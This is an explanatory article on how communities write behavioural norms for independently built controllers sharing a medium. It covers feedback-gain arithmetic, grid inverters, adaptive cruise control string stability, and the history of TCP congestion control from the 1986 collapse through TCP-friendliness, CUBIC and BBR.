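# Shared norms for independently built controllers: internet congestion control, grid codes, trading rules, spectrum sharing and AI agents

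## What a shared norm for independently built controllers is

The internet, power grids, stock markets and radio bands each have millions of automatic devices acting on them at once. Different companies build the devices and no single party runs them all, so the communities that depend on these systems have written rules for how the devices behave. Internet engineers wrote theirs after the congestion collapse of 1986, when increased traffic reduced the amount of data delivered. German grid rules once created a hazard by making solar installations switch off at the same frequency, 50.2 Hz. Similar rules have now been proposed for AI agents because, as Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) puts it, individually safe agents do not necessarily add up to a safe system.

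A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures something and acts on it. A thermostat, for example, reads a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a control engineering textbook, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation.

Feedback occurs when two systems influence each other. Cruise control uses feedback. When a hill slows the car, the controller adds power, which changes the speed it measures next. The controller can therefore hold 100 km/h without information about the slope or the weight of the luggage. Feedback can also make a system unstable if the corrections are too large or come too late.

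A shared medium is whatever all the controllers act on and through which they affect one another. A motorway lane is a shared medium because a car that brakes changes what the radar of the car behind measures. A norm is a published expectation, voluntary or binding, about how a controller behaves towards a shared medium. For example, the German motoring club ADAC advises drivers to stay 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. That advice concerns only what one road user does to the next, not the engine, the brakes or the make of car.

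### Why testing each controller alone is not enough

A controller might keep a quantity at a target value by correcting any deviation by 1.2 times its size. This multiplier is called the controller's gain. A deviation of 10 brings a correction of −12, which leaves −2. The next correction is +2.4, which leaves 0.4. The controller overshoots slightly, but each error is a fifth the size of the one before, so a maker who tested it on a bench would have good reason to ship it.

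If two of these devices are connected to the same quantity, both measure a deviation of 10 and both subtract 12, so the deviation becomes −14. Both then add 16.8 and it becomes 19.6, then −27.44, and the swings keep growing without limit. Neither device is faulty, and neither maker could have found the problem by testing a single unit.

With n controllers of gain k, all acting at once on the same reading, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − nk. The deviation shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive gains means that nk must be below 2. Suppose, then, that a community writes a norm that caps the gain at 0.5:

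| Controllers at gain 0.5 | Factor per round | A deviation of 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −5, 2.5, −1.25 |
| 4 | −1 | −10, 10, −10 |
| 5 | −1.5 | −15, 22.5, −33.75 |

The norm works for three controllers but fails for four, and the failure is hard to anticipate in practice. With three controllers, the error halves each round, just as it does with one. The only warning that a fourth will break the system is that the error changes sign each round.

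The result depends on the controllers acting at the same time. If the two devices with gain 1.2 took turns, each measuring after the other had acted, 10 would become −2 and then 0.4, as if there were only one device. Unequal gains change the result less. If the controllers act at the same time, the sum of their gains has to stay below 2.

The same arithmetic appears in an economic model of competition that goes back to Cournot, in which each seller sets its output in response to what its rivals produced last time. In 1959 Theocharis showed that, with linear demand and constant marginal costs, three sellers oscillate endlessly and more than three move ever further from equilibrium. Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz (2008), in *The Cournot–Theocharis problem reconsidered*, credit Palander with the argument as early as 1939. The limit is one lower than in the table because each seller reacts only to its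 rivals' output, not its own. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) note that McManus and Quandt "corrected and appraised" the result in 1961. It depends on sellers moving all the way to their best reply each round; if they moved only halfway, six could reach equilibrium.

### Inverters and cars

The problem occurs in hardware too. An inverter is the power-electronic device that connects solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to an alternating-current grid. The current it feeds in shifts the voltage it measures, by an amount that depends on the impedance of the wires and transformers behind the connection point. *An Interaction-Admittance Model for Multi-Inverter Grid-Connected Systems* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites the finding that when N identical inverters share a connection point, each one sees the grid's impedance multiplied by N. A group can therefore become unstable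 even though every inverter meets its specification. Inverters in the paper's model do not interact on an ideally stiff grid, which has no impedance, so a test on a very strong supply is the least likely to reveal the fault.

Shoubaki, Essakapian and Enslin (2015) argue in *Analysis and Mitigation of Harmonic Currents and Instability* that the standards for solar inverters test them under ideal conditions, that passing these tests does not guarantee stability on a realistic grid, and that crowding many small units into one area makes the problem worse. *Harmonic stability assessment for multi paralleled grid connected inverters* describes at least one field case, a Dutch distribution network with a lot of solar generation. Inverters there sometimes switched off when they should not have, or exceeded the limits on harmonics (distortions of the voltage or current wave). According to the same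 paper, power quality at a common connection point can fall short of the rules even when each inverter meets the grid code.

Picking a smaller number may not be enough, because the right number varies from place to place. Many inverters help hold the local voltage steady by supplying or absorbing reactive power in proportion to the voltage error. Reactive power is the part of the power flow that swings back and forth without delivering net energy. *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) implies that the slope of the inverters' response, called the gain, may have to be very small on some networks, and that instability becomes more likely as the network grows or its main line gets longer. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) adds that inverters near the far end of a long rural line need the gentlest slopes, so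 one uniform setting risks instability.

Control theory offers a rule, called passivity, that applies to each device separately but protects the whole system. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the combined system is stable if the phase angle of every connected subsystem stays between −90 and +90 degrees (roughly, if no device feeds energy into an oscillation), regardless of how many devices there are. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, so it also excludes some designs that would do no harm.

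Cars with adaptive cruise control can also be stable individually but unstable in a line. The system uses radar to follow the car ahead at a chosen time gap. Engineers call a car locally stable if it settles back to its proper distance when the leader drives at constant speed. They call a line of cars string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it travels from car to car. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) analyses a simple model in which a car adjusts its speed towards a target set by its distance, with a desired time gap T and a relaxation time τ, which measures how sluggishly it adjusts. Any positive T and τ make the car locally stable, but string stability needs T to be at least 2τ. With a time gap of 1 second and a relaxation time of 0.8 seconds, each car would be locally stable, but a line of them would not be string stable.

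In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles of car-following. They could not read the manufacturers' code, so they fitted a mathematical model to each car's measured behaviour and used it to test for string stability, which means that a change in speed does not grow as it passes back along a line of cars. None of the fitted models was string stable at either the shortest or the longest following setting. They then drove seven identical cars behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, until the last dropped below 25 mph, the minimum for its cruise control, and the system handed control back to the driver. The 6 mph slowdown had grown to 25 mph, or by about 23 per cent per car if spread evenly over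 the seven. Someone testing a single car behind a leader could easily mistake that for ordinary caution.

The road test included only one car model, and Gunter and colleagues warn that such systems may still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do. But Korbmacher and colleagues, reviewing the later experiments, conclude that the systems in commercial cars are still not string stable, and they blame manufacturers' preference for the comfort of the individual driver. That explanation seems fair, because the buyer feels a smooth ride while the jam forms several cars back.

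### Message format and behaviour

Some norms determine whether devices can communicate, such as the order of fields in a message, the meaning of each code or the shape of the plug, while others determine whether the devices stay stable once connected. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, makes this distinction for TCP, the protocol that most programs use to send data reliably. A standard for such a protocol covers both the information that the two ends exchange and mechanisms critical to performance. Floyd's example of such a mechanism is the rule that a sender reduces its congestion window, the amount of data it may have in transit, after the network drops a packet. Two computers can follow the first part of the standard exactly and still overload the link between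 them.

This difference affects whether makers comply. A product that gets the format wrong can't connect, so its maker finds out immediately. *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) gives the example of a website, which has to work with browsers and so has little choice but to follow the standards they follow. A maker who ignores a norm on behaviour faces no such penalty and may even benefit. Floyd worried that a vendor could make its sender more aggressive and advertise a "faster TCP", that other vendors would do the same, and that the escalation would leave the internet chronically congested.

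She also points out that a browser can get around the rule without changing the protocol, by opening several connections to the same server that each follow it. In the table above, this keeps k within its cap but raises n. Under the web standard of the time, a single-user client should therefore keep no more than two connections to any server. Anyone who writes a norm on behaviour has to decide what counts as one controller.

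A common message format can still help with stability. Cars need one to exchange messages, which let them react to more than the car directly ahead. Korbmacher and colleagues consider such cooperative cruise control the most effective remedy in theory, though they doubt that it will spread soon. A common format would not be enough, because the cars would also have to respond to the messages in compatible ways.

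### Prescribed algorithms and performance requirements

A norm on behaviour can specify the algorithm step by step, or it can specify only the externally observable response and leave the design to the maker. The second kind is called a performance-based requirement. For example, "correct half the deviation every second, using this code" prescribes an algorithm. "Never correct more than half the deviation in a second" is a performance-based requirement, which a tester can check by disturbing the device and measuring its response.

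Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed that their technical regulations should, wherever appropriate, specify products by performance rather than by design or descriptive characteristics. The argument for this is that it lets makers improve their products and keeps regulators from favouring one firm's design, whereas prescribing the algorithm would let people analyse the collective behaviour once, for everybody. TCP falls between these two approaches. Floyd says that the reduction of the window after a loss needs standardising, but that the details of one of the recovery procedures do not.

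A performance requirement needs a test that measures performance accurately. Gunter and colleagues offer an encouraging example, having characterised seven closed systems with GPS receivers and a five-parameter model. But their work also shows that such a test can make a product look better than it is. For the road test, their fitted model predicted a disturbance of 21 mph, while the real line of cars produced one of 25 mph.

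### Voluntary standards, conditions of access and law

Norms also differ in whether they are mandatory. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do something, for those who choose to do it, and states that the IETF does not try to mandate or police its use. UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a training text from the United Nations trade body, distinguishes voluntary product standards from mandatory product regulations. It distinguishes both from conformity assessment, the procedures for testing a product against either.

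A condition of access falls between a voluntary standard and a law. A grid operator, stock exchange or anyone else who controls access to a shared medium can refuse to connect equipment that does not meet their terms. Even if no statute requires compliance, the effect on an inverter maker is much the same as if one did. The open internet has no comparable control on access for most traffic.

Norms move between these categories. Nottingham notes that the World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines became the basis of many legal requirements, years after the consortium wrote them as voluntary documents. He thinks this order is sound because the market can reject a bad standard before a government makes it compulsory. The drawback for stability norms is that the flaws in a bad one may appear only once many devices follow it.

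### Five questions to ask of any norm

The gain calculation is crude, but it is enough to show what one needs to find out about any particular norm.

1. What signal does the controller react to? The devices in the calculation all read the same number at the same time, and that is why their corrections pile up.
2. What response does the norm require? A fixed cap on each device holds only up to some number of devices. The writers of the norm have either to guess that number or to find a response that does not depend on it.
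3. Who tests the response, and against what? A maker with one unit on a bench sees 10, −2, 0.4.
4. What happens to violators? Three devices that respect the cap of 0.5 have a combined gain of 1.5 and are stable. Add one device with a gain of 1.2 and the total is 2.7, so that every device, compliant or not, is part of a system that diverges.
5. How does installed equipment change? Suppose the community learns its lesson and cuts the cap to 0.1, but for new devices only. The three old ones still take up 1.5 of the available 2. Four new devices fit beside them and the fifth does not, whereas if the old ones could be adjusted as well, there would be room for nineteen in all.

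## The 1986 congestion collapse and the rules added to TCP

A program that sends a file over the internet hands it to TCP, which cuts it into packets. Gateways, now called routers, pass the packets from link to link. When packets arrive faster than the next link can carry them, the gateway holds them in a queue and drops any that arrive once its memory is full. The receiver acknowledges what arrives, and the sender resends any packet that is not acknowledged before a timer runs out. The window is the limit on how much unacknowledged data the sender may have in transit.

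A TCP sender is therefore a controller that measures when acknowledgements arrive and decides what to send next. In the early 1980s, the window mostly kept the sender from overfilling the receiver's memory. The rules did very little to make a sender slow down when the path to the receiver was overloaded.

### Nagle's warning

John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, encountered the consequences early. His company's private network joined sites in Michigan, California and England over links ranging from 1,200 to 10 million bits per second, and it was heavily loaded at peak times. The Arpanet, the main research network of the time, had enough spare capacity to hide the same faults. In January 1984, Nagle's *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* described how these faults combine.

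1. A large transfer starts and the queues at the gateways grow, so every packet takes longer to arrive.
2. The delay rises faster than the senders can update their estimates of it. Their timers expire while the packets are still waiting in a queue.
3. The senders transmit those packets again, so the queues now hold several copies of the same data.
4. The copies lengthen the queues, which adds to the delay and makes more timers expire.

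Eventually the buffers fill and the gateways drop packets. The links stay busy, but they carry mostly duplicates, and throughput falls to a small fraction of normal. Nagle named this state congestion collapse. He also reported that it is stable, since his team deliberately pushed their own network into it and the network stayed there. Adding memory to the gateways does not help, because the queues can then grow longer before any packets are lost, and a larger share of the queued packets will be duplicates.

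Nagle fixed one source of needless traffic, the sending of each typed character in its own packet with 40 bytes of header. His sender held back new characters until the receiver had acknowledged the earlier ones. He also made his hosts send less when a gateway returned a warning message. But his memo specified no standards and left all other TCP implementations unchanged.

### October 1986

In October 1986, throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32 Kbps to 40 bps, or from about 4,000 characters a second to five. It was the first of a series of congestion collapses. Van Jacobson of the laboratory and Michael Karels of the university found that the TCP in 4.3BSD, the university's version of the Unix operating system, was misbehaving. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) attributes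 much of the trouble to the "obvious" ways of programming TCP rather than to the protocol itself.

One example was the default window of eight packets in 4.3BSD. The Arpanet allowed at most eight packets in transit between any pair of gateways, so one conversation between Berkeley and MIT filled the path exactly, and a second one at the same time exceeded its capacity. Like the gain cap that worked for three controllers and failed for four, the default looked safe to anyone who tested a single connection.

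The timer was a worse problem, because the TCP specification suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time before resending a packet. Queueing theory implies that both the average round-trip time and the variation in it grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load as a share of capacity. Jacobson and Karels calculated that the suggested rule could cope with loads of up to 30 per cent. At 75 per cent, the Arpanet's load during one of the later collapses, they expected round-trip times to vary by a factor of sixteen.

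They recorded how this affected one transfer between two Sun workstations running the Berkeley TCP. The connection used 35 per cent of the available bandwidth and wasted the rest on retransmissions, sending one stretch of the file five times.

### Conservation of packets and slow start

Jacobson and Karels derived their remedies from one principle, which they called conservation of packets. Once a connection is running with a full window, it should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. The sender can easily follow this rule by waiting for acknowledgements, since each one shows that a packet has left. Acknowledgements cannot come back faster than the slowest link delivers the data, so a sender that transmits only when one arrives matches the speed of that link without measuring it.

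A new connection has no acknowledgements to pace it, so the old TCP sent a whole window at once. When a host on a 10 Mbps local network did this towards the 56 Kbps Arpanet, the first gateway received eight packets at 200 times the speed it could forward them. The burst often put the connection into a lasting cycle of retransmission.

Slow start replaces the burst by giving the sender a second limit, the congestion window, which begins at one packet and grows by one packet for each acknowledgement. The window therefore doubles every round trip and, despite the name, reaches 32 packets in only five. The sender never transmits at more than twice the rate that the path can carry. On the same pair of Suns, slow start raised throughput from 7 to 16 kilobytes a second over the recorded stretch, and throughput would have approached the link's full 20 had the transfer run longer.

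### A timer that measures variation

The second remedy keeps a sender from resending a packet while the original is still in the network. Jacobson and Karels's timer tracks the average round-trip time and the average size of the error in predicting it. After each measurement, it moves the average time an eighth of the way towards the new value and the average error a quarter of the way. The timeout is the average time plus four times the average error.

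Suppose the average round trip is 1 second and the typical error is 0.25 seconds, so the old and new rules both set a 2-second timeout. Then a queue builds up and one packet takes 1.9 seconds. The old rule moves its average a tenth of the way toward the new measurement, which raises the timeout to 2.18 seconds. The new rule raises its average to 1.11 and its typical error to 0.41, which raises the timeout to 2.76 seconds. If the next packet takes 2.5 seconds, only the old sender transmits a duplicate. On a quiet path the typical error shrinks, so the new timer detects a real loss sooner than the old one.

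The multiplier of four replaced an earlier value of two. *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, in the version published earlier in 1988 under Jacobson's name alone, had suggested a timeout of the average round-trip time plus twice the error, but this caused needless retransmissions at the start of connections on slow dial-up lines. On such lines the round-trip time can double with each round of slow start. If it has just risen from R/2 to R, the error is R/2, and adding twice that to R gives a timeout of 2R, exactly the delay of the next round. Adding four times the error gives 3R, which leaves a margin.

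If the retransmitted packet is lost too, a sender using exponential backoff multiplies its waiting time by a fixed factor, usually two, after each failure. Because a sender does not know how many others share the path, Jacobson and Karels held that no gentler scheme has any hope of working. They gave an argument from control theory rather than a proof, and cited a mathematical result by Kelly for the general case.

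### Why the increase is slower than the decrease

With reliable timers, a timeout almost always means a lost packet. Damage in transit affected well under 1 per cent of packets on most paths, so a loss probably meant that a gateway's buffer had overflowed. Every sender could therefore use timeouts as a signal of congestion, without any change to the existing gateways.

Jacobson and Karels used a simple model of the queue to work out the response:

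L(i) = N + gL(i−1)

L(i) is the average queue during interval i, which lasts about one round trip, and N is the amount added by new traffic. The last term is the load carried over from the previous interval, and g is the fraction carried over, including the retransmissions that the leftover traffic causes. With N = 10, the queue settles at 12.5 packets if g = 0.2 and at 100 if g = 0.9. If g reaches 1, the queue never settles. At g = 1.2 it grows from 10 to 22, 36, 54 and so on, because each interval's queue adds more than its own length to the next.

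If a queue grows exponentially, senders that cut their windows by a fixed number of packets each round cannot keep up, so they have to cut them by a constant factor instead. Jacobson and Karels chose to halve the window at each loss.

Jacobson and Karels warned that a symmetrical increase, in which the window grows by some percentage whenever no packet is lost, would oscillate wildly and deliver poor throughput. A network fills more easily than it empties. If a path holds 16 packets and the window is 22, the extra six sit in a queue at the slowest link, and conservation of packets keeps them there because each time the gateway removes one, an acknowledgement releases another. The queue drains only if the link has spare capacity, and the time this takes grows with the load ρ as 1/(1 − ρ)², so it is 25 times as long at 90 per cent load as at 50. Recovery from overshooting is therefore slow,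 and percentage growth overshoots by more as the window gets larger.

The window grows by about one packet per round trip. Engineers call the combination of this steady growth and halving after a loss additive increase and multiplicative decrease. After a timeout, the sender records half its current window, drops to one packet, uses slow start to get back to the recorded value, and then adds one packet per round trip. A sender that loses a packet at a window of 16 goes through 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 10 and so on, reaching 16 again after eleven round trips.

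The principle behind the rules was better founded than their constants. Jacobson and Karels called their reasoning for halving the window after a loss "handwaving". They argued that if a connection in steady state loses a packet, another connection has probably just started, and each should get half the path. They thought the increase of one packet per round trip was almost certainly too large.

In their test, four pairs of machines each transferred a megabyte over the same 230.4 Kbps link between the laboratory and the university. The windows were large enough for any two transfers to overflow the link's queue.

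| | Without congestion avoidance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | about 11,000 | 8,281 |
| Retransmissions | about 4,000 | 89 |
| Speed of each transfer (kilobytes a second) | 8, 5, 5, 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5, 4.5 |
| Link capacity lost | about 6 of 25 | none |

Jacobson and Karels had chosen the test conditions to provoke congestion, though they noted that everyday use was not far from them. The result is convincing on waste but less so on fairness, because two of the new senders still got nearly twice as much bandwidth as the other two. Jacobson and Karels traced the difference to the receivers' software. The slower pair were sending to machines with older software that delayed acknowledgements, which made the senders release packets in bursts of five to seven.

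### Two unequal senders

Jacobson and Karels adopted additive increase and multiplicative decrease from a group at Digital Equipment Corporation, after hearing Raj Jain present it at an IETF meeting in 1987. Chiu and Jain (1989) explained in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* why it moves senders with unequal shares of capacity towards equal shares. In their model, every sender gets the same one-bit signal showing whether the network is overloaded, and all senders react at once.

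Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 20 packets per round. Sender A starts with 2 packets per round and sender B with 14. Each adds one packet per round until the total passes 20, and then both halve their rates.

| | A | B | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| First overload | 5 | 17 | 22 | 12 |
| After halving | 2.5 | 8.5 | 11 | 6 |
| Second overload | 7.5 | 13.5 | 21 | 6 |
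| After halving | 3.75 | 6.75 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Third overload | 8.75 | 11.75 | 20.5 | 3 |
| After halving | 4.38 | 5.88 | 10.25 | 1.5 |

Suppose two senders, A and B, share a link and B is sending faster. Raising both rates by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves the difference. Neither sender needs information about the other's rate, the link's capacity or the number of senders.

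If both senders subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, the difference would stay at 12. If both grew and shrank by percentages, B would always have seven times as much as A. If they grew by percentages and subtracted a fixed amount, the gap would widen in every cycle. Chiu and Jain proved that, among linear rules that rely on the one-bit signal alone, the decrease has to be multiplicative and the increase has to include an additive part. A purely additive increase reaches equal shares fastest.

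Unlike the gain cap, this rule pulls any number of senders towards equal shares. More senders can still cause larger swings, since a hundred senders that each add a packet can overshoot the capacity by a hundred packets. Chiu and Jain acknowledged that their model omits feedback delays, which differ between senders, and wrote that convergence is not guaranteed when these differences are large.

### From Berkeley Unix to a host requirement

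Jacobson and Karels put their algorithms into the Berkeley TCP, where beta testers tried them. The Berkeley code was also used commercially, including on the Sun workstations in their trace. Jacobson and Karels had presented slow start to the IETF in February 1987 as "soft-start", and Nagle suggested the present name on the IETF's mailing list a month later.

*Requirements for Internet Hosts*, edited by Braden (1989), then turned the algorithms into a norm by setting out what any computer on the internet has to implement. It states that a TCP "MUST implement this algorithm", meaning slow start combined with congestion avoidance. The new timer and exponential backoff are also mandatory, as is a rule devised by Phil Karn. Karn's rule addresses retransmitted packets, whose acknowledgements might belong to either copy and so can't be used to measure delay reliably.

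The document defined compliance as meeting every MUST but set up no body to check it. Braden conceded that most existing implementations failed the requirements in some way and called the specification an ideal to move towards. He appealed mainly to vendors' self-interest. He warned that those who failed to update their software would "leave a trail of unhappy customers", and that word of defects spread fast among internet users. One vendor had seen the use of a slow 9.6 kb line rise from 10 to 90 per cent after it adopted the new timer.

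That last argument was probably the strongest, though it fits some rules better than others. Slow start and a good timer speed up the connection that uses them, but halving the window mostly benefits other people's traffic, so Floyd's worry about a "faster TCP" applies to that rule.

Braden's document gave the rule by reference to Jacobson's paper. The steps first appeared in an internet document later, in the IETF's *TCP Slow Start, Congestion Avoidance, Fast Retransmit, and Fast Recovery Algorithms*, which drew largely on two textbooks. The IETF's *TCP Congestion Control* then specified that a sender may be more cautious than the algorithms allow but must not be more aggressive. This moves the norm some way from a prescribed algorithm towards a performance requirement, as does the idea of TCP-friendliness.

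### What they left to the gateways

The internet's architecture favoured fixing congestion in the hosts. Gateways kept no record of individual connections, so traffic could take another route if a gateway failed. Hosts could treat lost packets as a sign of congestion without any change to the gateways, whereas Digital's scheme required every gateway to set a new bit in the packets it forwarded.

Jacobson and Karels thought that senders could keep total traffic within capacity, but that only a gateway, where the flows meet, had enough information to divide that capacity fairly. They called gateway control the next big step. In their view, a gateway should detect congestion early, while small adjustments can still cure it, and drop packets from any host that takes more than its share. A misbehaving host would then lose most of its packets whether or not its maker had followed the norm.

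Nagle had wanted the same protection since late 1983, when a faulty host on the Arpanet sent copies of one packet as fast as the network would take them. The host ignored the gateway's warnings and cut Ford's network off from the Arpanet for several hours, until it crashed. He proposed that a full gateway discard the newest packet from the host with the most packets in the queue, but he had not tried it.

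Without such gateways, senders could find a path's limit only by overfilling its buffers. Jacobson and Karels measured windows of 8 to 12 packets on the Arpanet, although the path itself held 4 or 5, so the rest waited in queues. They expected their own increase rule to be "much too aggressive" if gateways dropped packets earlier, so hosts would then have to cut the increase by a factor of about four.

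## TCP-friendliness, from a throughput formula to a test of harm

The host requirements of 1989 specified how TCP software must respond to a lost packet, but no rule obliged programmers to use TCP. Streaming audio and video can tolerate some packet loss, so a growing number of programs in the 1990s sent their data over UDP, a simpler protocol that leaves the sending rate to the program. Many of these programs kept sending at the same rate however many packets the network dropped. The internet was no longer a small, close-knit community, and *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1998) argued that it could no longer rely on every developer to write software that slowed down when the network was congested.

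One danger was unfairness, because a program that does not slow down takes the capacity that TCP senders give up. The other was a new kind of congestion collapse, which Floyd illustrated in *Congestion Control Principles* (RFC 2914) with a simulation of three TCP connections and one UDP stream sharing a 1.5 Mbps link. The UDP stream then had to cross a second link of only 128 Kbps, about 9 per cent of the first link's capacity. All the figures below are percentages of the shared link's capacity.

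| UDP sent | UDP delivered | TCP delivered | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 26.3 | 8.4 | 64.5 | 72.8 |
| 58.4 | 8.4 | 32.8 | 41.2 |
| 87.6 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Once the UDP program sends faster than its last link can carry, it gains nothing by speeding up further. Its extra packets displace TCP traffic on the shared link before the next router discards them. Unlike the collapse Nagle described, which sustains itself, this one ends when the load falls. Floyd nevertheless thought it was probably the largest unresolved danger of its kind, and worried most about programs that respond to losses by sending more, for example by adding error-correcting data.

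### The formula

Floyd and Fall wanted a definition of acceptable behaviour that a router could check without access to the sender's code. They called a flow (the packets of one connection) TCP-friendly if it arrives no faster than a standard TCP connection would send in the same circumstances. TCP's rules of additive increase and multiplicative decrease determine that speed. Suppose a connection loses one packet each time its window reaches W packets.

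1. The window falls to W/2 and then grows by one packet per round trip, so it needs W/2 round trips to get back to W.
2. Its average size over that time is 3W/4, so the connection sends 3W/4 × W/2 = 3W²/8 packets for each one it loses.
3. The loss rate p is therefore 8/(3W²), which means that W = √(8/(3p)).
4. The connection sends 3W/4 packets of B bytes in every round trip of R seconds. Putting in the value of W gives the rate:

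rate = 1.22 × B / (R × √p)

The constant is √(3/2), or about 1.22. With packets of 1,460 bytes, a round trip of 100 milliseconds and a loss rate of 1 per cent, the window swings between about 8 and 16 packets. The rate is 1.22 × 1,460 / (0.1 × 0.1), or roughly 179,000 bytes a second (about 1.4 Mbps). If the loss rate rises to 4 per cent, the permitted rate halves. If the round trip shortens to 20 milliseconds, the rate rises fivefold, so nearby users get a larger share under the formula, as they do under TCP.

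The formula is approximate. Its constant depends on details such as how often the receiver sends acknowledgements, and one early derivation for a common configuration put it at 0.94, which would lower the example to 1.1 Mbps. How p is measured matters more. *Revisiting TCP Congestion Control Throughput Models & Fairness Properties At Scale* (Philip, Ware and colleagues, 2021) reports tests with 1,000 to 5,000 connections over a 10 Gbps link. The formula's median error was 45 to 55 per cent when p was the packet loss rate, but at most 10 per cent when p was the rate at which senders halved their windows. The two rates diverge on a crowded fast link because a sender may halve its window only once for several packets lost together. A router can count the packets it drops, but it has no record of when senders halve their windows.

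### Floyd and Fall's router tests

Floyd and Fall proposed that routers look for offending flows only during congestion, and only among the flows using the most bandwidth. A router would give an offending flow's packets lower priority or drop more of them. Floyd and Fall suggested three tests for identifying these flows.

In the TCP-friendly test, the router measures its own drop rate, assumes the largest packet size on the link, and restricts any flow that arrives faster than the formula allows. It cannot observe a flow's round-trip time, so it uses the shortest possible one, twice the delay of its own link. If that delay is 5 milliseconds, the assumed round trip is 10 milliseconds, and at 1 per cent loss the limit is about 14 Mbps. A flow whose real round trip takes 100 milliseconds could then send at ten times its TCP-friendly rate and still pass, so the test is useful mainly on long links,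 such as those across an ocean.

The test for unresponsive flows avoids this problem by looking only at changes in loss and sending rates. According to the formula, a flow should halve its rate when the loss rate quadruples. Floyd and Fall would restrict a flow if the loss rate had risen more than fourfold and the flow was still sending at over 90 per cent of its earlier rate. A flow sending at 2 Mbps would have to drop to 1.8 Mbps to avoid restriction. The router would lift a restriction only after the flow had fallen to half its earlier rate. The test cannot detect unresponsive flows while the loss rate is steady.

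The last test would catch even a connection that followed TCP's rules exactly, if it took far more than its share of the bandwidth while others were losing packets. With two flows the threshold is about 90 per cent of the bandwidth, and it falls more slowly than an equal share does as the number of flows grows.

Floyd and Fall's case for these tests was based on incentives. In 1998, a user who ignored congestion got more bandwidth and faced no penalty. Floyd and Fall conceded that a software company would not want to be blamed for degrading the internet, but they thought such social pressure was not enough. Users cannot identify the people they compete with for a link, so any penalty has to come from the network. Two years later, Floyd still described router penalties as something proposed in papers.

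### CUBIC and BBR

The formula also implied that standard TCP, known to engineers as Reno, leaves much of a fast long-distance link idle, which became a problem as links got faster. To fill a 10 Gbps path with a 100-millisecond round trip, a connection can lose only about one packet in five billion. Because it adds only one packet per round trip, it needs about 95 minutes to return to full speed after a single loss.

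CUBIC, described in a 2008 paper, grows its window as a cubic function of the time since the last loss. It behaves much like Reno on slow or short paths but is more aggressive on fast, long ones. The paper's title still called it TCP-friendly. Linux adopted it as the default, and it carried a significant fraction of the internet's TCP connections before anyone submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015. The IETF published an informational description in 2017 and made CUBIC a proposed standard only in 2023.

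Google's BBR (Bottleneck Bandwidth and Round-trip propagation time) departs further from Reno. It estimates how fast the path can deliver data and how long an uncongested round trip takes, and sets its rate from those estimates. Reno and CUBIC speed up until a buffer overflows, which adds delay for everyone on the link. BBR's designers wanted to avoid that delay. BBR entered the Linux kernel in 2016 and appeared in an IETF draft in 2018. Duke and Fairhurst conclude in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, the IETF's current guidance, that deployment does not depend on IETF publication.

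Measurements of the first version, BBRv1, gave other users reason to object. When Philip and colleagues put one BBRv1 connection on the 10 Gbps link with thousands of Reno or CUBIC connections, it took 40 per cent of the link, although an equal share would have been 0.1 per cent or less. It took about the same share against a thousand competitors as against five thousand, probably because BBRv1 did not slow down when packets were lost. CUBIC also took more than an equal share, getting 70 to 80 per cent of the link when competing with an equal number of Reno connections. BBRv1 flows also interfered with one another in a 2017 experiment cited by Duke and Fairhurst, in which several of them sharing a link with a small buffer caused sustained packet loss.

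Google revised BBR twice. The revisions reduced the packet loss and made BBR respond to congestion signals it had previously ignored. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* that all Google sites used BBRv3 by 2025. BBRv3 sometimes gets less bandwidth than a competing algorithm. In *Making Congestion Control Algorithms Insensitive to Underlying Propagation Delays*, Illick, Roger and colleagues played a YouTube video, which uses a variant of BBRv3, while downloading a file from OneDrive, which uses CUBIC, over the same 50 Mbps connection. CUBIC got more bandwidth in all five trials, but the split depended on the delay to each server. With a delay of 12 milliseconds for OneDrive and 37 for YouTube, the video ran at 18.3 Mbps and stalled for 5.9 seconds. When they swapped the delays, it ran at 12.4 Mbps and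 stalled for 72.2 seconds.

### Is an equal share per connection the right aim?

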